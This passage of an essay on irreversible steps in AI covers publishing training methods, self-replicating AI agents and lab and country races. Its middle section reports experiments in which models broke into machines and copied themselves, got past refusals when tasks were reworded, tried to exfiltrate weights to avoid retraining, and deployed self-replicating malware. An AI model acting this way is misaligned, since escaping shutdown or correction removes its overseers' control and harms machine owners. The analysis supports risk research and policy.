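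A published paper leaves out some of the skill needed to use its method. DeepSeek ran the training on 512 chips at once, and its paper credits 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that a meaningful share of efficiency gains is specific to particular developers, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

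AI can now also supply part of that skill. A model that writes and repairs training code can give a beginner some of the help an experienced engineer would, and if its weights are public, that help will remain available after the engineers retire. It is less clear whether a model could recover a method that everybody had forgotten. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used a training technique to suppress models' memory of well-known algorithms, then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms. Stronger models will probably do better, but in practice they wouldn't need to reinvent a method, because copies of the papers and code would survive.

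For AI, then, hardware is a better candidate for uninvention than published training methods. If the few companies that make advanced chips stopped for a generation, their successors might have to relearn a lot about making them, even if every training method were still in print.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Because publication is permanent, researchers have to judge its effects beforehand. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a test for research that people could misuse. Researchers consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They consider the same for defenders, along with whether an effective defence exists, how many people would work on it, and how easily it would spread. People gain most from a publication when they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but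 not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the lock problem. Criminals once used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, though they leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

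*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that computer security companies also warned that openness would discourage innovation, and that their industry doesn't appear to have suffered much. This precedent answers worries about trade secrets better than worries about misuse. Even for software, openness has become riskier now that GLM-5.3 can turn published patches into attacks.

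Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept that another group will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is nearly the opposite of the marginal-risk standard, and it avoids every developer excusing itself by pointing at the others. It is a good way to choose a rule for everyone, but a laboratory that follows it alone may achieve as little as Szilard did while Joliot kept publishing.

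The test is also hard to apply to a general method such as DeepSeek's. Lone criminals gained little from the method itself because they lacked the computing power to use it. Those in the Goldilocks zone were mostly universities, start-ups and smaller AI companies, and few of them were attackers. Defenders had nothing specific to repair. Most of any harm would come through models that other people trained later, and no one in January 2025 could have estimated that harm with much confidence. The test works better for narrow findings, such as a new way to remove a model's safeguards.

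### Restricting what people publish or study

Laboratories already withhold a growing share of their methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes this to commercial interests, which don't reliably keep dangerous methods secret. A company has a commercial reason to hide a harmless method that saves it money, but may have none to hide a dangerous method that saves it nothing. Secrecy can also make AI less safe, because published research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

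Governments could require secrecy instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists possible American precedents, including the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government keep patent applications secret. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) would reserve such powers for extremely narrow and dangerous subjects. It warns that governments could abuse them and notes that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information anyway.

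The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would go much further and restrict the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

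One of the proposal's co-authors gave a reason for including research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips. A limit on computing power alone would therefore not prevent much of this research, and the resulting methods would make the limit less effective. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and that the approach would probably fail if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

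A few people with eight chips would be much harder for inspectors to spot than a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance but takes no position on which research to prohibit. Deciding that may be the hardest part, since a method that makes training models cheaper also makes safety experiments cheaper. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

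American physicists did eventually organise something similar. In June 1940 Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission. The war made this easier, and so did the fact that almost every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. An AI researcher today can post a method online without asking an editor.

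## Can self-propagating AI agents be stopped after release?

A self-propagating agent copies itself, unlike a published paper or a file of weights, which does nothing until somebody uses it. Stopping the agent therefore requires removing copies faster than new ones appear. Security specialists have been trying to do this with ordinary malware for almost forty years, with mixed results.

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. It copied itself far more often than Morris had intended, which made many machines extremely slow, but administrators largely cleared it within days. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies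 took over most of the web addresses it used to fetch instructions, so its makers could do little with it, but about a million computers still carried it six years later.

The two clean-ups differed mainly in who had to act. Professionals ran the small internet of 1988, and many of them knew each other. Conficker infected the computers of ordinary people, most of whom didn't know it was there, and many never installed the patch Microsoft had released before the worm appeared. Nobody eradicated Conficker, but it eventually stopped doing much harm.

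Patches work against ordinary worms because each worm can break in only in the ways its maker chose in advance. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2017. WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and patched computers were safe from that route. An AI agent could look for a different weakness on each machine, so patching one flaw would not stop it from trying others.

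### What a copy needs to keep going

A complete replica of an agent includes the model's weights and the software that runs them, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The agent needs five things to persist without its developer, and different people could withhold each one.

| What the agent needs | Who could cut it off | How well that would work |
|---|---|---|
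| Weights | The developer, by guarding them | Only if nobody has published or stolen them |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, owners of hijacked machines | Quickly for rented machines, slowly for hijacked ones |
| Money or stolen resources | Banks and payment companies | Poorly if the agent steals computing power directly |
| Ability to set up copies | Developers, by training models to refuse; owners, by repairing flaws | Refusals fail on altered open models; repairs help where owners install them |
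| Survival of removal attempts | Security teams and police | Only if they find copies faster than the copies multiply |

An agent could also copy only its instructions and tools and send every question to a hosted model. It would spread easily, but the company hosting the model could stop all the copies by closing the account they use. That would not stop an agent that carries an open-weight model with it, and nobody can recall the weights.

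That leaves computing power as probably the best target for defenders. A capable model needs a lot of memory, and usually specialised chips, for as long as it runs. A running copy also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on those chips. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models around, so the traces don't stand out on the machines that would be most useful to an agent.

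### From separate skills to whole copies

The UK's AISI separately tests many of the skills an agent would need to self-propagate, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. In results published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks (recounted in Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The scoring was generous, because a model needed to succeed only once in ten tries, which a model with a 7% chance of success per try would do about half the time.

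AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a 60% success rate on its self-replication tests, up from 5% two years earlier. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI thought the models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

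Scores on separate skills also overstate a model's ability to complete a whole task. If a model needed five steps to copy itself and got each one right 60% of the time, it would succeed in about 8% of attempts. That rate would still be worrying outside a laboratory, because software can keep trying.

A year earlier, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had tested the whole task. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves and use copying to avoid being shut down. They warned that people could eventually lose control and that such systems might "form an AI species". Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reported that 11 of 32 models in a later study copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself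 from being killed".

The claim went well beyond what the experiments showed. Air and colleagues point out that in the Fudan group's 2025 work, the agent had direct access to the machine it copied itself to, so it didn't have to break in. Under those conditions, a model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70% of the time. Installing software on a computer you've been given access to is routine system administration, and doing it doesn't show that an agent could escape from anyone. However, the Fudan researchers say in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that earlier evaluations tested only parts of the task, and that theirs was the first to test the whole task.

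One line of research tested the skills needed for autonomous replication separately, and the other tested them together under easy conditions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared them and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies pointed in opposite directions. The rating applies to the evidence, not to how likely replication is. Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and several experiments since then have tested much more of the process at once.

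### The experiments of 2026

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave agents a harder version of the Fudan task. Each agent had to break into another machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software to run it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 in 81% in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, and it needs only one data-centre chip, which costs a dollar or two an hour to rent.

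These percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all attempts was about 15%. But refusals are weak protection here, because the researchers could often get around them by describing the task differently.

The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. That is less alarming than a leading model escaping, but it means a hosted model could start a population of agents that its own developer cannot switch off.

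In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could still attack more machines.

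But these targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple weakness, lacked the defences a company would normally have, and stored login details where a real website rarely would. The researchers also told the agents where to find the next machine. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines with suitable chips that it could reach and break into, and Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

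Guan and colleagues tested an AI worm in a more realistic setting, an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and household devices. The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single chip. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to about 20 of the 33 machines on average, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws.

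Most of the small devices couldn't run the model, so copies there sent their queries to infected machines with better chips. Defenders can focus on those machines, because a copy that can't reach one can't use the model. However, no single machine was essential. The researchers had also put known weaknesses into the network, which made it easier for the worm to spread than it might be in a well-run company. But they deliberately left out any means of hiding, which a criminal would include.

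Smaller models can use more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

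Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Success in a simplified test may not carry over to devices whose owners have kept some of the security steps. Still, Opus went from 6% to 81% on the Palisade task in nine months, so a forecast of a few months is plausible.

### What has happened outside the tests

Anthropic said in October that it had not yet found a fully uncontrolled AI replicator, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026). Ordinary criminals also seem to be some way behind the researchers. In June, a security specialist told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found in real use wasn't very good, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). That assessment may not remain true for long.

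An agent that can copy itself may not try to. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The setting was artificial, but the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about its situation, so a low rate in ordinary tests is less reassuring.

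In a more recent Anthropic test with a more ordinary setting, researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked them to translate a shared program into a different programming language. The agents had conflicting goals and ended up attacking one another with self-replicating malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic designed the test to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use. An agent given a routine programming task had launched software that could spread by itself, although the malware did not copy the Claude model.

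### Could anyone shut a population down?

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described the threat of *rogue replication*, in which autonomous agents acquire their own resources and evade attempts to shut them down. This is a different problem from a model misbehaving on its developer's computers, because the developer can search those computers and cut their power.

In a 2026 assessment quoted by Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that the agents of February and March could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation or kept one running against "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down". METR added that the risk could increase rapidly. A public authority facing copies on strangers' machines in dozens of countries would have a harder job than the company, since it would need warrants, foreign help and the cooperation of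 owners who might not know their machines were running copies.

Fast replication makes agents harder to stop. In the Palisade experiments each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 16 million in a day, though the agent would run out of suitable machines long before then. The number of poorly secured machines with the right chips would therefore limit its early spread, and security teams would hardly slow it.

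Defenders have a better chance of stopping agents that replicate slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to take days to double. Suppose 100,000 copies are running and, without interference, would double every four days, or grow about 19% a day. Removing 15% of the copies each day would not quite stop the growth. Removing 20% a day would reduce the population to one copy in about seven and a half months, and removing 30% would take about two months.

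Repairing vulnerable machines also helps, by slowing the spread of new copies. If owners repaired enough devices that the population doubled only every eight days, removing 9% of copies a day would shrink it. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses, and dividing networks so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the rest.

This arithmetic is too optimistic because it is based on the last copies being as easy to find as the first. Conficker suggests they are harder to find, since defenders clean well-managed machines early and the remaining copies are on devices that nobody looks after. An off-brand television box may never receive a fix, and its owner has little reason to throw it away while it still plays films.

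Eradicating every copy is therefore much harder than keeping their number too small to matter. Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

How many surviving copies it takes to matter depends on what the agent can do. A few thousand copies of a weak model on television boxes might be no worse than what remains of Conficker, but even a few copies of a model that could help build a biological weapon would be more dangerous. Conficker never learned anything new on its own, so fixes made against it in 2009 still worked years later. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic says that agents are getting better at passing on their own adaptations to later copies. A small population that survived a clean-up might then grow again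 in ways the clean-up had not addressed.

### An irreversible step that nobody schedules

A self-propagating agent is easier to deal with than published weights in one respect. It constantly needs electricity, chips and a network connection, which defenders can take away or use to trace it. By contrast, a file of weights can sit on a disconnected hard drive for decades.

Removing every running copy of an agent would not undo its release if the weights were public, because anyone could start another population from the same file. In the Palisade experiments, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. Taking down that page would have blocked those downloads, but most of the successful agents copied the weights directly from the machine they started on.

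Released model weights spread only when people choose to copy or download them, and the developer chooses the release date. A self-replicating agent can spread from a single launch, and the person responsible may not know what they have launched. Robert Morris chose when to release his worm in 1988 but badly underestimated how fast it would copy itself. In a test, Anthropic's researchers asked for a translated program and received malware.

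The commitment point can therefore come well before anything starts to spread, when somebody decides which networks an agent may reach and what it may do there without asking. Guan and colleagues took precautions at that stage. They kept their worm inside a virtual network with enforced limits, built in containment features, and have so far shared the code with nobody outside the team. A company makes a similar decision each time it gives thousands of agents access to the open internet, usually with much less thought because it expects them to do office work.

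## When does an AI race become hard to leave?

No single event, such as a model release, marks the point when an AI race becomes hard to leave. Each developer sets its pace by guessing what the others will do, and all of them may end up going faster than they would choose to alone. Any developer could stop, but it couldn't make the others stop, so it has lost the option it once had of developing AI slowly without falling behind.

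A developer may find a race hard to leave because it has spent money or signed contracts on the assumption that it would keep racing, or because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. The race may also have created laboratories, lenders and government programmes that depend on it continuing. Even if the developers agree to stop, each must be able to respond in time if another cheats, and the time available can shrink as the pause goes on.

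### What the spending binds companies to

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). In July the figure had been nearly $2.4 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, but some of the difference comes from adding Oracle to the original four companies. Alphabet's share in October was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it had been a year earlier, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

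About $1.3 trillion of the October total is rent on leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, including equipment, energy and construction. Not all of the total is for AI, since it includes Meta's consumer gadgets and content licences for Alphabet and Amazon.

Apart from these promises, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have already spent $1.1 trillion on AI infrastructure since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). The companies can't recover that money whatever they do next, so having spent it isn't in itself a reason to continue. But continuing is cheaper because they already own the chips.

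The promises are harder to back out of. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, went through the five companies' filings in July and separated their borrowing (about $430 billion) from leases that had not begun and purchases they had agreed to make. The leases and purchases are not debt, but they are contracts, and some run for 30 years.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows what an exit can involve. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that Meta agreed to rent the site for only four years from 2029, an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to 20 years. If Meta leaves before the 20 years are up, it has promised to cover the bondholders' losses. The cost of leaving will therefore depend on what the building is worth to somebody else at that point.

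That price would probably be highest when Meta most wanted to leave. If Meta alone lost interest in AI, cancelling would be realistic, because another company might take over the building and a chip maker could sell Meta's cancelled order to the next customer in the queue. Cancelling would be much more expensive if all five companies pulled back together, as they would under an agreed pause, because there would be few other tenants and no queue.

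Turning the data centres to other uses looks more promising, because the chips that train a new model can also run an old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs its owner 100 under contracts the owner can't escape. It would earn 130 if the owner used it to develop a better model, 90 if it only ran existing models for customers, and nothing if it stood empty. Giving up the better model would reduce the owner's earnings by 40. The 100 doesn't affect the choice, because the owner pays it either way.

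The owner would still lose 10 overall, and a company that had borrowed expecting 130 might not survive. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now spend more cash than they bring in, and Oracle doesn't expect to return to a cash surplus until 2028, as IT之家 reports. Their lenders and landlords have a stake in continued growth even if nobody in the companies does. But the contracts mostly commit the companies to having enormous computing power, and only indirectly to using it to build more dangerous models.

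### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fear of a rival's lead would remain even if every contract had a free exit clause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. (Koh also worked on the speed-limit rule for regulators.)

In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero, which is a pause, to full speed. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so it never falls. The *safety threshold*, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm is above the threshold. Once either firm is, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and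 falls, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises.

*Racing* means going at full speed whatever happens. When two firms are level with each other and at the threshold, *pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, pacing means that the other goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader decides when to slow down to let it catch up.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the main result. A firm's own full-speed development raises its profit at a rate of 2 per period, a rival's full-speed development lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1. If both keep pace with safety, they develop at half speed and each firm's profit grows at 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to profit growth, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster rate is below 0.5.

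But suppose a firm decides alone, and its rival will race whatever the firm does. Dropping to half speed then cuts the firm's own growth from 2 to 1 and does not reduce the damage from the rival. The firm therefore does better by racing as long as the disaster rate is below 1.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
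| Above 1 | Only pacing |

(This holds exactly if the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold. If it grows with distance, a single "effective" rate takes its place.)

When the risk is low, each firm would race even if the other went slowly, because it could do better by pulling ahead. When the risk is high, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival were determined to race, because avoiding some of the danger is worth more to it than the lead it would lose. In both cases, the firms' beliefs about each other matter little.

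In the middle case, with an effective disaster rate of 0.9, two level firms that pace are each worth 0.40 for every unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if they race, so both would be about 16% better off pacing. But neither firm can get this gain by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

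The technology, the profits and the danger are the same in both outcomes. The firms race because each expects the other to, and if both came to expect pacing instead, pacing would be just as stable. In theory, the two firms could easily leave such a race together, though either would find it hard to leave on its own. The prospect that the race would restart if either firm stopped pacing can be enough to keep both pacing.

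This gives some purpose to public statements that would otherwise seem empty. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down the most advanced AI. By September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, it had 1,386 signatures. That month Dario Amodei called for slowing down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

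If the risk is low in the model's sense, none of this can change anything. In the middle case it might, because each company learns that people inside its rivals would also like to slow down. This is still weak evidence about what those rivals will do, because a company that fully intends to race also gains if the others slow down, and so has a reason to say it favours pacing. The letter's request for tools is more useful than a request for promises, since tools could let companies and governments check whether others are slowing down.

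### Where the model puts the danger of waiting

Firms in the model cannot always choose pacing, even when the disaster rate favours it. If they pause when they are already well ahead of safety, their existing models stay above the threshold and keep creating risk until safety catches up, and the firms give up growth in the meantime. Once they are far enough ahead of safety, two evenly matched firms would rather keep racing.

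With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, that distance is small. The firms will wait if safety can catch up within about an eighth of a period, and race forever if it would take longer. This is the closest thing in the model to a commitment point. Past it, the agreement that both firms would have welcomed a little earlier is no longer in their interest, even though nobody has signed anything or released any weights. A pause would be more attractive if the firms could withdraw the models that are already too capable, but they can't do that once the weights are released or the methods published.

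Secrecy also makes pacing harder. AI companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. If each firm sees only what its rival has released, a firm could race in private and build a lead before its rival noticed. The rival would then start racing too, but too late to undo the lead.

In the middle case, pacing therefore survives only if firms keep models hidden for less than a certain time. With the same numbers, that limit is about 0.61 of a period when the disaster rate is 0.9 and about 0.09 when the rate is 0.6. Pacing requires much more openness when the danger is mild than when it is serious, because firms have less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

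The model has only two firms and leaves out contracts and sunk costs. It assumes that safety advances at the same rate whether or not the firms pause, and that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, which real developers sharply disagree about. In the model, two firms that believed the disaster rate was 0.3 when it was really 2 would race. The firms also count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh point out.

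### Why a pause between countries may run out of time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long an agreement between two countries to stop racing could last. The paper's example is a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts. Each side would need to catch the other cheating and restart its own programme before the cheater gained too much. The time it has to do so is the *response window*.

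In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. When the pause begins, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. Once the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer new ideas to borrow, so if it secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, while the time needed to close it in secret gets shorter.

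The agreement holds if neither country wants to cheat and both are willing to pay for the inspections. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheater gets if the other side catches it in time. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than cooperating once *p* reaches about 32%.

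Inspectors don't have to be very good to have a 32% chance of uncovering a secret programme within a 12-month window. They need a discovery rate of about 0.032 a month, which means they would take 31 months on average to uncover one. A shorter window requires a higher rate for the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and at Gan's assumed cost of inspections, it would pay for a rate of at most 0.056 a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.89 months for inspectors to have a 32% chance.

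| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating, after inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, both countries can support the agreement through month 31.8. The example ends there because, after that point, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

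If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the last workable month for an agreement falls from 18.9 to 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and the last workable month moves to 25.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start. Gan finds that no agreement is possible in that case unless inspections get cheaper.

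None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and on strategic control, and the cost of inspections is just as hypothetical. The assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss is especially doubtful. In the same calculation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

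The example also assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks in the game, a leader that discovers cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this, so it isn't deterred. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the threat to restart is believable immediately, but the benefit of cooperating is so much smaller that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

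More danger helps an agreement by giving both sides more to lose, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, until the danger is so great that nobody believes the threat holding the agreement together. Even in the main example, deterrence works only by changing incentives, and at the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The catch-up time shrinks in Gan's model because the number of chips keeps growing, and this result depends on fewer assumptions than the date does. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep the catch-up time at 12 months, but Gan takes the growth as given. The spending commitments matter more for sustaining this growth than as a reason to race. Companies that have signed decades-long leases and bought their chips years ahead will keep filling data centres during a pause unless somebody releases them from the contracts.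 Using those chips to serve customers is peaceful and makes a pause affordable, but it also leaves each country with more chips that it could secretly turn back to research.

### The last months before the hydrogen bomb

American officials once considered delaying a step of this kind. In 1952 a State Department panel of consultants on disarmament proposed postponing the first test of a thermonuclear (hydrogen) device, which was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research in the Second World War. The department later published the panel's memorandum, *The Timing of the Thermonuclear Test*, in its official record of American foreign relations.

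The panel thought that this might be the last good chance to agree with the Soviet Union that neither side would test such a weapon. The agreement would have needed no inspectors, because a thermonuclear explosion is large enough for the other side to detect from abroad. Bush and his colleagues thought the United States would lose little by delaying, since it already had a growing stock of ordinary atomic bombs.

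The government went ahead with the test on schedule. The device exploded with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear design in August 1953 and a full two-stage weapon in November 1955.

All the pressures that make a race hard to leave were present to some degree. A task force of more than 10,000 people was already working on the test in the Pacific, and sending them home would have wasted much of the preparation. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would use a delay to get ahead. In September 1952, less than two months before the test, the government also opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, largely because supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly.

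It is hard to say how much the panel's plan would have achieved. Soviet physicists had been working on their own design since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leadership would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on regardless. His judgement is a serious reason to doubt that a delay would have led to a ban, but a weaker argument against the delay itself, since the United States could probably have spared a few months of its lead.

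The test in November 1952 permanently ended the possibility of the two governments agreeing that nobody would ever be the first to test. A ban after that would have left the United States with knowledge that the Soviet Union lacked, so the Soviet government had little reason to accept one. Other forms of restraint remained possible, and in 1963 both countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

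### Missiles that governments took back

MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, followed a similar course. The United States began flight tests in 1968. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons, including MIRVs. The United States put its first MIRVs into service two months later. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

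Flight testing was the commitment point because of what each side could verify. Each could watch the other's test flights from a distance and count its missile silos by satellite, but satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. Once the tests had succeeded, a ban would have required inspectors to look inside the missiles, which neither government would allow at the time. The Livermore laboratory designed the warheads for the first American MIRVs, which shows that an institution created for one stage of a race can last long enough to supply the next, though not that the laboratory caused the decision.

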